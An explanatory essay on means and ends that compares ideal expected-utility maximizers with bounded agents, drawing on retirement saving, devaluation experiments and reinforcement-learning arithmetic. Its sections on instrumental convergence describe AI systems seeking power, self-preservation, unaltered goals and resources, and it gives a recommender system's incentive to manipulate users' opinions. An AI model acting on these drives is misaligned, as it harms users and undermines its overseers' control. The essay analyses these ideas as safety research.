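# Why ideal expected-utility maximizers do not turn means into ends, and why bounded agents can

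## Means, ends and two kinds of decision maker

People often keep pursuing a means after the end it served has gone, or after they have more of it than they could ever use for that end. Retirement savings are a well-documented case. Workers save for decades so that they can spend the money in retirement, but many then do not spend it. Blanchett and Finke (2025), in *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings*, studied 2,500 American households with at least $100,000 in financial assets and found that married couples aged 65 withdrew about 2.1% of their savings a year, compared with the 4% allowed by a common rule of thumb. Households in the study spent roughly 80% of their pensions and other lifelong income, but only about half of what their savings and other income made available. New Zealanders behave similarly. *Older People’s Voices 2024*, from Te Ara Ahunga Ora Retirement Commission,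 reports that 71% of older people with assets spend only the returns or keep growing their assets.

Some of this caution is sensible, because nobody knows how long they will live, care in old age can cost a great deal, and some people want to leave money to their children. Blanchett and Finke accept these reasons but argue that they don't fully explain the caution. In one earlier survey that they review, only a quarter of retirees gave a bequest as a motive, and Icelanders also avoid drawing down their assets, although they have comprehensive public health care. *Half of Retirees Afraid to Use Savings*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a 2018 survey in which half of the retirees agreed that a falling balance would cause them discomfort even if it fell because they were spending the money on the retirement goals it was meant for.

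A saver like this may still be insuring herself against a long old age. She may be following a rule (save, and don't touch it) that served her well for forty years and that she has never re-examined. Or she may now want money for its own sake. Her case raises the question of whether any agent who pursues a means for long enough comes to treat it as an end, or whether this depends on the shortcuts people take because they cannot think everything through.

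### Means, ends and the agents that pursue them

An end, or terminal value, is something an agent wants for its own sake. A means, or instrumental value, is something an agent wants only because it expects it to bring about an end. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, gives the example of opening a car door. People do this to drive somewhere, not because they enjoy opening doors, whereas someone who likes chocolate needs no further reason to eat it. An activity such as cooking can be a means to dinner for one person and an end for another.

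An ideal expected-utility maximizer has fixed utilities over outcomes (numbers for how much it wants each one) and always picks, instantly and without effort, the action with the highest probability-weighted utility. Suppose such an agent wants only to hear a concert. It queues for a ticket because a ticket raises its chance of hearing the concert. If the orchestra cancels, the agent leaves the queue as soon as it learns the news, however many tickets it has queued for before, because the ticket never had any utility of its own. According to *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, instrumental goals in a well-functioning mind last only as long as they are useful.

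Every person, animal and trained AI system is a bounded agent, meaning that it has limited time, memory and computation. It cannot work out the consequences of each action from scratch, so it stores and reuses the results of earlier experience. For example, someone who has gone to the same box office every Friday for ten years may be halfway there before she remembers that the season is over.

Researchers who build learning agents use two terms to make this more exact. Reward is what a state is worth in itself, and value is the reward an agent can expect from that state onward. In chess, the only reward comes with the result. A queen brings no reward, but it has a high value because players with an extra queen usually win. Players do not recompute this at every move. They learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns and reuse that estimate, which makes it a stored value. It is usually a good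 guide, but it misleads a beginner who refuses to give up a queen when the sacrifice would force checkmate.

Unlike reward, value depends on what comes next. The LessWrong entry notes that anyone who adds up instrumental values along a chain of events may therefore count the same good more than once. For example, a ticket is worth having because of the concert, so a concertgoer who adds the ticket's value to the concert's value has counted the concert twice. Counting this way would give her a reason to collect tickets.

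No real system is an ideal maximizer. Even the retiree's calculation is too hard in practice. Blanchett and Finke cite the economists Shefrin and Thaler, who thought it unrealistic to assume that investors can work out the best amount to spend each year without knowing how long they will live. The ideal is a standard of comparison, like a frictionless slope in mechanics. It describes an agent that drops a means as soon as it stops being useful, so when a real agent is slow to drop one or keeps pursuing it, that behavior needs explaining. An agent can be ideal in this sense even if its ends are trivial or monstrous.

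### Power and instrumental convergence

Power is a general ability to bring about outcomes, through resources, influence or options kept open. A traveller whose ticket is valid on any train has slightly more power than one whose ticket is valid only on the 9:15. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", and counted riches, reputation and friends among its forms. He also noticed that people can use these to gain more power, so power grows faster as it accumulates.

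The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis and discussed five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unaltered, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. The argument does not assume any particular final goal. For example, more matter and energy can help an agent calculate the digits of pi or make paperclips. Bostrom added that resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent that cannot easily obtain them or turn them into something useful.

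The thesis concerns only means. A robot fetching coffee has a reason to avoid an oncoming truck, because a destroyed robot cannot deliver coffee. But the online companion mentioned above adds that if self-sacrifice were the best way to get the coffee delivered, a robot without a survival instinct might accept it more readily than a person would. Bostrom makes a related point about the word "drive", which Stephen Omohundro had earlier used for these tendencies. Filing a tax return is a fairly convergent means among people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with most other plans, but we would not say that people have a drive to file one.

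Few people come to love filing a tax return, even though it is useful for many ends, so such usefulness cannot be enough to turn a means into an end. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill suggested that association also plays a part. Power and fame greatly help people get the other things they wish for, and he thought the strong association that results makes people desire them directly, in some characters more than anything else. A tax return has no such association with pleasant things. Power is therefore the natural test case. It serves almost every end, so agents pursue it often and by many routes, and a bounded agent has more occasions to store a high estimate of its worth than it has with nearly any other means. Power is also the means at issue in the dispute over whether AI systems will seek it and how much that should worry people.

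### Three conditions that look alike

Two agents can seek power with equal energy for quite different reasons, and an onlooker may not be able to tell them apart.

Power may still be useful. Hobbes attributed to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power", but he did not put it down only to greed. He thought that a man with moderate power often cannot secure even that without acquiring more, and that this is why the greatest kings busy themselves with laws at home and wars abroad. A means can also stay useful after the end seems to have been achieved. Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximizer whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking if nothing else it could do has a higher expected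 utility. Its reasoning is sound and its end has not changed. By their own account, many retirees who are reluctant to spend their savings also still have a use for them. In an insurer's survey that Boyle (2026) reported in *Allianz Life*, 39% of retirees were hesitant to spend, and the reasons respondents gave most often for such reluctance included outliving their savings and paying for care.

A different agent seeks power because it relies on a stored estimate of power's value that was right when formed but that it has not revised since circumstances changed. Its ends are the same, and it would give up the pursuit if it recalculated. Habit is similar but need not involve any estimate. A habit is an action that its usual setting triggers and that persists even when the agent no longer wants the result. Mill distinguished habit from desire, writing that "we may will from habit what we no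 longer desire for itself".

Finally, an agent may want power for its own sake. Mill gave the example of money, which he thought was originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. Yet people often want to possess money more than they want to use it, and this desire keeps growing as their desires for the things it could buy fade. Intrinsification is the change by which something an agent pursued as a means becomes an end. It must happen over time, because nobody can want a thing only as a means and for itself at the same moment. Mill thought this change was sometimes good, since he held that virtue also starts as a means to happiness and that people do well to love it for itself.

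An agent can also want power for its own sake without having gone through such a change. Mill allowed that power and fame, unlike money, give some immediate pleasure from the start. So even when we know that an agent values power for itself, we can learn how it came to do so only from its history. Hobbes described men who take pleasure in contemplating their own power and who carry conquest further than their security requires. He thought that their neighbours, who would otherwise be content within modest bounds, must then expand too in order to survive. Since both groups expand, their armies look much the same to a neighbouring kingdom, even though only one group wants power for its own sake.

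### The devaluation test

The three conditions can be told apart when the end loses its value, which a devaluation test brings about deliberately. An experimenter trains an agent to pursue some means, then makes the end worthless or breaks the link from means to end, and observes whether the agent keeps pursuing the means.

*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses the usual form of the test. Mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before the test, the researchers let them fill up for 45 minutes, on one day with the flavour they had worked for and on another with a different one. They then counted presses on a lever that delivered nothing. If the mice had tasted the drink again, they could have learned during the test that they no longer wanted it, and the test is meant to measure what they do before learning this. Mice with limited training pressed less after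 filling up on the flavour they had worked for, so their pressing had depended on wanting the drink. The other form of the test leaves the drink as attractive as before but reverses the link between pressing and the drink, so that pressing now prevents delivery. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, set out both forms and found that the second did not detect habits in people.

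The test uses only behaviour, so it can also be applied to software. In the simulations of *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, the researchers trained agents to head for the left exit of a maze-like space and then moved the goal to the right exit. Agents with less training before the switch changed course more quickly.

The result of the test should depend on why the agent was seeking the means. If it wanted power because power was useful, it stops as soon as it knows that power is no longer useful. If it was acting on an outdated estimate, it carries on at first and stops once experience or reflection has corrected the estimate. If it wants power for its own sake, it carries on even when it knows that the power will bring nothing further. A single quick test therefore cannot distinguish an outdated estimate from a new end. Distinguishing them requires a follow-up that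 gives the agent more time or prompts it to think again.

Christopher Hsee and three colleagues came close to running both steps on people, in experiments that Chicago Booth Review's *Why You’re Working Too Hard* (2013) describes. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates, which they ate afterwards. The researchers told them in advance that they could not take leftovers away, so a chocolate beyond what a participant would eat was worth nothing to her. People who needed only 20 presses per chocolate earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3. A second experiment used jokes, which appeared on a screen within a fixed three minutes, so that anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number averaged 6.6. Participants earned 11.3 when left to themselves, but those whom the researchers first asked to think about how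 many they wanted earned 6.9, and were happier. If people had come to want a pile of jokes for its own sake, it is hard to see why that question would have shrunk the pile. They had simply not done the sum. (This was not quite a devaluation test, since the surplus was worthless from the beginning, and a few minutes of button-pressing may be a poor model of forty years of saving.)

The test can also make purposeful behaviour look like habit when the outcome keeps some of its value. In several studies, people who had eaten their fill of a snack kept pressing the key that earned it, and the experimenters took this for habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They ran a version with 107 students in which the reward was money and the devalued outcome cost the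 participant money. Most students then behaved as if they were pursuing a goal, and apparent habits were more common among those who had misunderstood the instructions.

That weakness is more serious when the test concerns power or money rather than food. An experimenter can spoil a mouse's appetite for one flavour, but power and money serve so many ends that removing one leaves many others. A retiree who has given up on travel may still worry about paying for a nursing home, so we can't tell from her untouched savings whether she is being prudent, is still saving for a goal she has dropped, or values the money for its own sake. A fair test has to remove every use at once, as the rule about leftover chocolates did, and the agent has to know that those uses are gone.

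## Why an ideal maximizer's means keep no worth of their own

An ideal expected-utility maximizer would drop the means in any fair devaluation test because of how it chooses. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes such an agent's choice using four elements: the possible outcomes, the available actions, a utility for each outcome, and the probability of each outcome given each action. In his example, someone's sister has a deadly pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She will live with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not.

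To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability given that action, then adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3, so the agent gives it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the rule that one ought to maximize expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

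### Utility and expected utility

Utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to actions. Both are numbers, but Yudkowsky compares them to two data types in a programming language that never converts one into the other. He illustrates the confusion between them with a philosopher who holds that everyone is selfish. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher answers that she must have valued that choice above the others. That only means the action had the highest expected utility, which is true of any choice an agent makes. It doesn't identify the outcome she was trying to bring about, which was her son's survival.

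This scheme assigns a number to the act of giving penicillin but not to penicillin itself, and the act leads directly to an outcome. Means enter the scheme when the agent represents the chain of events from action to outcome. If some state B reliably leads to a desired state C, however B comes about, the agent can plan in two steps, first finding a B that leads to C and then an action that leads to B. Yudkowsky treats the instrumental value of B as only a convenience for such planning, to be discarded wherever B doesn't lead to C. For example, a person who wants to drive to the supermarket needs to get into her car, but she wouldn't tear the door off with a steam shovel to do it.

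On this account, instrumental value depends on beliefs about what causes what. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would fight to keep it away from her sister, even though her wishes for her sister had not changed.

The comparison with data types overstates the separation, though. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility attaches to any state of affairs an agent can consider, including means and actions. Schwarz uses a rule Richard Jeffrey discovered in the 1960s, which averages the utilities of the different ways a state of affairs could turn out, weighting each by how likely it is if that state of affairs comes about. In one of his exercises, a person wants to win the lottery so that she can travel the world. Winning and travelling has a utility of 10, winning and staying at home has a utility of 0, and she is 90% confident that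 she would travel if she won. Winning therefore has a utility of 9, on the same scale as the travel. Schwarz also shows that, on standard assumptions, an act's expected utility equals its utility, so converting one into the other need not be an error.

The argument about means still holds, because Schwarz makes the distinction differently. His "intrinsic utility function" consists of the agent's utilities for possibilities that settle everything she cares about. These utilities are compatible with any beliefs, and together with her beliefs they determine all her other utilities. If the lottery player learns that she can never travel, the utility of winning falls from 9 to 0 without any change in her basic desires. In another exercise, a person wants a party invitation, stops wanting it when she hears that Bob will be there, and wants it again when she hears about free beer. Her basic desires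 can stay the same throughout.

A related result covers chains of cause and effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents decision problems as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Informally, an agent has an incentive to control a variable as a tool if it would matter to the agent to be able to choose its influence on that variable separately from its other effects on the world. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision to the variable and on to the agent's utility. For example, suppose a system recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate opinions. The paper proposes rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's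 original preferences. This removes the path from opinions to utility, and therefore the incentive, although the posts may still change opinions as a side effect.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) contains a similar theorem about intention, by which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if such a path runs through it. Removing the path is what a devaluation test does when it breaks the link from means to end. How often the agent has pursued the variable before makes no difference to either result, except where the past has left causes that still operate. (The diagrams show only whether an incentive can exist. They can't show how strong it is.)

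### A key and a chest

Suppose that a key costs 1 unit of utility to fetch and opens a chest whose contents are worth 10. The agent is 90% sure that the chest is there. If it stays where it is, it gets 0. If it fetches the key, the expected utility is

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

so it sets out. On the way it learns for certain that someone has taken the chest away. For an agent that has not yet paid any of the cost, the same sum is now

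0 × 10 − 1 = −1

and staying put is better. If it has already paid half the cost, going on is worth −0.5, so it still turns back. The half it has spent is the same whatever it does next and drops out of the comparison.

The agent may have fetched the key on a thousand earlier days and found the chest on 900 of them. Those trips affect its choice only by giving it the probability of 0.9. Once it knows that the chest is gone, they no longer matter. An agent that had stored the value 8 and reused it would keep walking to fetch the key.

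The ideal agent responds to what it believes, so weaker news has a weaker effect. If it assigns probability p to finding the chest, fetching the key is worth 10p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 0.1. A rumour that lowered p from 0.9 to 0.2 would still leave the trip worth 1, and the agent would go. An observer who knew the rumour was true might wrongly think the agent had come to value keys for their own sake.

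An agent confuses means with ends when it pursues a means further than its own ends and beliefs warrant because it mistakes the means' usefulness for intrinsic worth. The ideal agent avoids this confusion in the case of the chest, but four harder cases seem to show an ideal agent falling into it.

### Accumulation without limit

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of failing in the lock, independently of the others. If the chest is 90% likely to be there, the first key adds 0.95 × 9, or about 8.6, to the agent's expected utility. A spare adds about 0.43, because it helps only if the first key fails, and a second spare adds about 0.02. If fetching each key reduces utility by 1, the agent fetches one key and no spares. If it reduces utility by 0.01, the agent also fetches both spares and then stops, since a third would add only about 0.001. If fetching keys didn't reduce utility at all, the agent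 would never have a reason to stop.

Bostrom expects the same pattern on a much larger scale. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet might still gather resources from the rest of the universe, to build stronger defences or computers that work out better uses for the planet. Each addition would be worth less than the last, but could also take fewer resources to obtain. He also argues that caring much less about the distant future than about the present would not by itself make an agent stop expanding, because the same discount applies to the resources it would collect in 100 million years and to those it would use to send a probe for them.

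An ideal maximizer that keeps collecting resources has not mistaken them for ends. For example, it may collect keys because each one slightly raises the probability of opening a chest. If the chest disappears, all the keys lose their worth at once. If the agent became certain that more resources could make no difference to its end, it would stop seeking them. In practice, an agent that keeps some doubt about everything may never become that certain.

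### Wine that always improves

An agent that saves something for later ought to use it at some point, but it can be hard to say when. In a 1983 passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it.

Suppose the wine is worth n to an agent that drinks it on day n and nothing to one that never drinks it. Whatever day the agent chooses, the next day would have been better. No action has the highest expected utility, so the agent cannot follow the instruction to maximize it. An agent that compares only today with tomorrow will wait every day and never drink the wine.

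Looking further ahead does not help the agent, because it would abandon any plan once it predicted its own later choices. It does better to open the bottle today if it expects never to open it later, but better to wait if it expects to open it on some later day. Suppose it plans to drink on day 50. That plan makes sense only if it would never drink after letting day 50 pass. But if it reached day 51 expecting never to drink, it would open the bottle then, and knowing this on day 50, it would wait.

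*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) examines several puzzles of this kind. In one, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for every day he first spends in Hell. God repeats the offer every evening, and the man accepts each time because it looks like a good bargain. He spends eternity in Hell while his credit in Heaven grows by two days at a time, so he looks much like a miser. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne trace his mistake to judging each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. An ideal agent would not choose in this way, which Schwarz calls "myopic".

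In another of their puzzles, an agent that makes no such mistake still ends up badly off. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. Staying matters most to her, and after that she wants as much apple as possible. Any single piece seems worth taking, because one more does no harm if she takes finitely many others, and if she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway. If she decides on all the pieces at once, she can reject this argument, because taking every piece is worse than taking none, though there is still no best number to take. If she decides piece by piece but can bind herself, she might commit to a million pieces. If she can't bind herself, and is sure that taking one piece has no influence on her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally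 required to take every piece and lose the Garden. They blame her inability to bind herself and hold that each of her choices was rational.

Other philosophers find that hard to accept. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against the principle behind the defence, that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Bartha, Barker and Hájek, in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, point out that someone could drain money from an agent like Eve through a series of trades, as if her preferences were circular, although they have no obvious defect.

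This dispute is about whether expected-utility theory gives good advice in infinite cases, and neither side needs to suppose that the agent has started to want a means for its own sake. The wine's owner still gets no utility from an undrunk bottle, and she would throw it out if it turned to vinegar. The man in Hell still cares about his days in Heaven only as days he will spend there. But these cases limit the claim about ideal agents, because an agent can forgo its end forever without being confused about what the end is, and the definition of an ideal agent specifies what it does only when a best action exists.

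A small risk of losing the wine can restore a best day to drink it. If the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each day, a plan to drink on day n is worth n × 0.99ⁿ, which is highest on days 99 and 100, so the agent waits about three months and then drinks. If the wine's quality grew by 2% a day instead of by a fixed amount, the plan's expected value would keep rising the longer the agent waited, and there would again be no best day.

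### Choosing to value a means

An ideal agent may have good reason to turn a means into an end on purpose. Suppose a neighbour could give the agent help worth 10 today, in return for help tomorrow that would leave the agent 4 worse off. The two will never meet again after that, and nobody else will hear of the exchange. Once the agent has received the help, it gains nothing by returning the favour, so it will not. The neighbour foresees this and refuses, leaving the agent with 0.

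If the agent could alter its own utilities so that breaking a promise counted as a loss of 5, and could show the neighbour that it had, it would repay, because losing 4 is better than losing 5. It would end up with 10 − 4 = 6 by its original utilities, so it has a reason to make the change. Threats can work the same way. Carrying one out often harms both sides, so the victim may believe the threat only if the person making it wants to carry it out regardless. The philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier discussed agents who do better by becoming disposed to keep such promises or carry out such threats. Bostrom makes the point about software, which might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had. He treats this as an exception, since an agent usually serves its present ends best by keeping them.

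The altered agent would fail a devaluation test. If the neighbour died overnight, it might insist on repaying the heirs, even though this would serve none of the ends it had the day before. A means has become an end, which is intrinsification. Yet the agent made no mistake, either in working out that having the new end would serve its old ones or in pursuing the new end afterwards. Strictly, because an ideal agent has fixed utilities, the agents before and after the change are two different ideal agents.

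The agent would not need a new end if it could bind its actions in another way. If an enforceable contract imposed a penalty of 5 for not repaying, the agent would repay to avoid the penalty. Repaying would remain a means, and the agent would stop repaying if a court struck down the contract.

### A utility function that lists the means

The remaining case is an agent whose utilities include the means from the start. Suppose that holding the key counts for 2, on top of the 10 for the chest's contents. Fetching the key is then worth 2 + 9 − 1 = 10, and after the chest has gone it is still worth 2 − 1 = 1. The agent therefore acts consistently with its utilities when it keeps fetching keys with nothing left to open.

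This agent is not confused either. For it, the key is an end. If anyone is confused, it is the person who wrote the list, perhaps in the belief that an agent would neglect keys unless it wanted them for themselves. Yudkowsky describes people who make this mistake about evolution. They suppose that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. In fact it would eat because starving creatures leave few descendants. An extra entry for the means is unnecessary for getting the agent to use it, and it remains when the means has stopped being useful. (Designers who reward learning systems for intermediate steps run into this problem in practice.)

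### Does everything maximize something?

If an agent that collects useless keys may simply have a utility function that favours keys, we could say the same of any agent that seems confused. A miser who keeps hoarding long after he has stopped wanting anything money can buy would count as a perfect maximizer of hoarding. No agent could then be confused, so being free of confusion would not distinguish an ideal agent from any other.

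The objection predates its use in debates about AI. In *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen criticized a "definitional egoism" under which people count as maximizing their own utility as long as their choices are consistent. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches. We can treat it as a maximizer by supposing that it prefers exactly those twitches to everything else. The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this observation to argue that an agent can maximize expected utility without being directed at a goal in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as sound but holds that he overlooked an important connection between consistency and goals.

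Schwarz makes a similar move deliberately. He describes Emily, who chooses a red mug over a blue one more or less at random and later turns down £1 to swap them. She has broken the rule if utility attaches only to mugs and money, but not if her utilities also cover the experience of giving up something she owns, as Schwarz allows. Allowing this is sensible when the aim is to represent everything that motivates a person. But it also makes the theory so flexible that we can never use it to show that Emily values a mug by mistake.

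The objection fails for the key and chest because the example fixes the utilities in advance. The chest's contents are worth 10, the trip has a utility of -1, and nothing else counts. An agent that fetches the key after learning that the chest is gone therefore loses 1 and gains nothing. The objection works only if we choose the utilities after seeing what the agent does.

With a real agent we have no such list, so we need to limit the utility functions we consider. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well the hypothesis that a system is optimizing a given utility function predicts its behaviour. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest for seeking cheese, and one that always takes the uniquely best route scores highest. So that not every system counts as perfectly maximizing something, they can let utility depend only on the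 state of the world and exclude the system's own actions. This rules out a function that merely lists the creature's twitches.

The argument rightly allows for an agent that likes keys for their own sake, since holding a key is a state of the world. Wanting keys and acting on an old estimate of their use are different hypotheses, and a devaluation test that gives the agent time to reconsider can distinguish them. Offering the agent a small sum for the key can too, since an agent that had wanted only the chest, and knew it was gone, would sell. The word "confusion" has a definite meaning once we have independent grounds for saying what the agent's ends are.

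Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such grounds are ever fully objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it. We can always describe a goal in more detail, and they see no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits a system. The same difficulty arises in interpreting misers, since no finite series of tests will separate every version of wanting money from every version of wanting to be ready for anything.

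They also describe a maze with no cheese in it, where all routes are equally good and an aimless mouse is indistinguishable from an ideal cheese-seeker. A devaluation test can have the same problem. If fetching the key had no downside, an ideal agent with no use for it would be indifferent to fetching it, and we could learn nothing from seeing it do so. The test is informative only when pursuing the means has a downside, as it does here.

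The claim about the ideal agent is still certain, but only because it follows from a definition. An agent that recalculates everything without using time or resources assigns no separate value to a means that has stopped being useful. No experiment could disprove this. If an agent kept walking to the key after the chest had gone, we would conclude that it was not an ideal maximizer of the utilities we had given it. For the same reason, we cannot use the claim to predict what any actual person, animal or machine will do.

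Yudkowsky did not offer the scheme as a description of a working mind. He suspected that the human brain does not clearly distinguish means from ends, so that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief. He also called the scheme a hopelessly inefficient way to make decisions, because it treats each complete plan as a separate action. With ten possible moves at each of twenty steps, an agent would have to evaluate 100 billion billion plans before making its first move.

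## How limited computation gives means a stored value

If an agent has ten possible moves at each step, a computer that evaluates a billion plans per second would need about 3,200 years to evaluate every twenty-step plan, and adding one more step would raise that to about 32,000 years. Chance adds to the work, because one move can lead to several situations and the agent has to plan for each.

An agent can avoid some of this computation. Different plans often pass through the same situation, so the agent can work backward from the last step, find the best move in each situation once, and reuse the answer for every plan that reaches it. This works well for a key and a chest, which involve only a few situations. But the number of situations also grows exponentially with the number of relevant facts. With 100 yes-or-no facts, the world can be in more than 10³⁰ different states. An agent usually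 has to learn how its world works as well. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) calls fully optimal choice under those conditions "radically computationally intractable". People run out of capacity much earlier than computers do. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) notes that planning's demands on working memory soon become unrealistic as plans get longer.

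### Planning and stored values

Researchers distinguish between model-based and model-free strategies for choosing actions. A model-based agent has a model of its world, which records what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth. It plans by using this model to trace the consequences of its options before it acts. If it learns that the chest is gone, it updates the model, and its next plan changes.

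A model-free agent keeps a single number, the stored value, for each action in each situation, and it favours actions with high values. It does not trace what those actions lead to. For example, it might store only a value of 9 for fetching a key, whereas a model-based agent represents the whole sequence of fetching the key, opening the chest and taking the contents.

It learns these numbers with a simple rule. Write Q for the stored value of the action it has just taken, r for the reward it received, and Q′ for the stored value of the best action now open to it. The prediction error δ is

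δ = r + γQ′ − Q

and the agent then replaces Q with

Q + αδ

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one surprise moves the estimate. Ideally the agent would compare its prediction with all the rewards that follow, but it usually can't wait that long. As Dolan and Dayan explain, it uses its next prediction in place of the rewards still to come.

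Suppose that γ is 1, α is 0.1 and all the stored values start at 0. On its first trip the agent picks up the key, which brings no reward, and then finds 10 in the chest. The stored value of opening the chest rises from 0 to 1. On the second trip, picking up the key leads to an action with a stored value of 1, so the stored value of fetching the key rises to 0.1. Over many trips both values settle around 9, the average yield of a chest that is full nine times in ten. (The agent knows what the walk costs and subtracts it separately when deciding whether to go.)

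Value has spread backwards here from the end to the means. The rule adds r and Q′ together, so reaching a state with a high stored value reinforces fetching the key just as a reward would.

### Twenty-one wasted trips

The ideal agent turned back as soon as it learned that the chest was gone. A purely model-free agent cannot use that news, because its stored value of 9 includes no information about the chest. According to Daw and colleagues, a stored value stays the same until the agent takes the action and experiences the new result, even if the agent already knows about the change. So the agent subtracts 1 for the trip from the stored 9 and sets out.

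To keep the arithmetic simple, let it store one value for the whole errand. Every trip now brings 0, so the prediction error is −Q and the rule takes a tenth off the estimate each time. After n trips the estimate is

9 × 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 5.3 after five trips, 3.1 after ten and 1.09 after twenty. That is still more than the trip costs, so the agent goes once more. The estimate falls to 0.98 and the agent stays at home from then on, having made 21 wasted trips.

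With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent would have stopped after 4 trips, and with 0.01 it would have taken 219. But faster learning has a drawback. Even in good times, the chest was empty one day in ten. An agent that halved its estimate after every empty chest would abandon a good chest after four unlucky days in a row, and it would never discover its mistake, because it learns only from the trips it makes. At a learning rate of 0.1, it would take 21 unlucky days in a row to bring the estimate down from 9 to the point where the agent stops.

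The agent corrects itself more slowly if it keeps separate stored values for fetching the key and opening the chest. On the first wasted trip, picking up the key leads to an action that still has a stored value of 9, as the agent predicted, so the value of fetching the key doesn't change. The value of opening the chest falls when the agent finds the chest missing, and this lowers the value of fetching the key on later trips. If both values start at 9, the stored value of fetching the key after n wasted trips is (9 + n) × 0.9ⁿ, and the agent makes 37 trips before it stops. Each further link in the chain adds to the delay, and money and power are often many links away from whatever people want them for.

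### Why a bounded agent should store values at all

People and other animals seem to use both strategies. Daw and colleagues proposed that, for each action, the brain relies on whichever strategy has the more certain estimate. They simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray. Early in training, planning gave the more certain estimates, because a single experience improves the model and therefore every plan that uses it, whereas a stored value builds up only through repetition. But each step of a search introduces some error, and looking up a stored value requires no search. After long training, the stored value of pressing the lever was more certain, and the simulated rat kept pressing even after the food had lost its worth.

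The simulated rat kept using planning to decide whether to enter the tray, an action only one step from the food. It also kept using planning to decide whether to press the lever when it had two actions that earned different foods, because it then had less experience with each. Experiments on real rats had found a similar pattern.

In this model, the agent's uncertainty about an action's stored value depends on its past experience of that action. Hearing about a change it has not yet experienced doesn't make it less certain. If the agent has made a thousand trips to the key, it is as certain of the estimate of 9 the day after the chest disappears as it was the day before.

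*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) gives time a larger role. Its agent plans only when it expects better information to be worth more than the reward it would lose while planning. That loss is the planning time multiplied by the average reward per unit of time. The information has value only if it might change the agent's choice, either by showing that the action that seems best is worse than another or that an action that seems inferior is better.

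Suppose that planning would reveal whether the chest has gone, but would take time that lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. If the chest has gone, planning saves the agent a wasted trip, which is worth 1. Planning is therefore worthwhile only if the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the chest has gone. Below that, the agent does better on average by going to the chest without planning. Over a thousand trips, it saves 100 in utility by not planning and loses 21 on wasted trips.

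This trade-off is worthwhile, even though each of the 21 trips was a mistake by the agent's own standards if it had already heard the news. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction about habits. A habit can be rational because, with enough experience of a stable environment, it leads towards the most rewarding behaviour, and because using it takes so little computation. But it can still produce individual actions that are irrational given what the agent now believes and wants.

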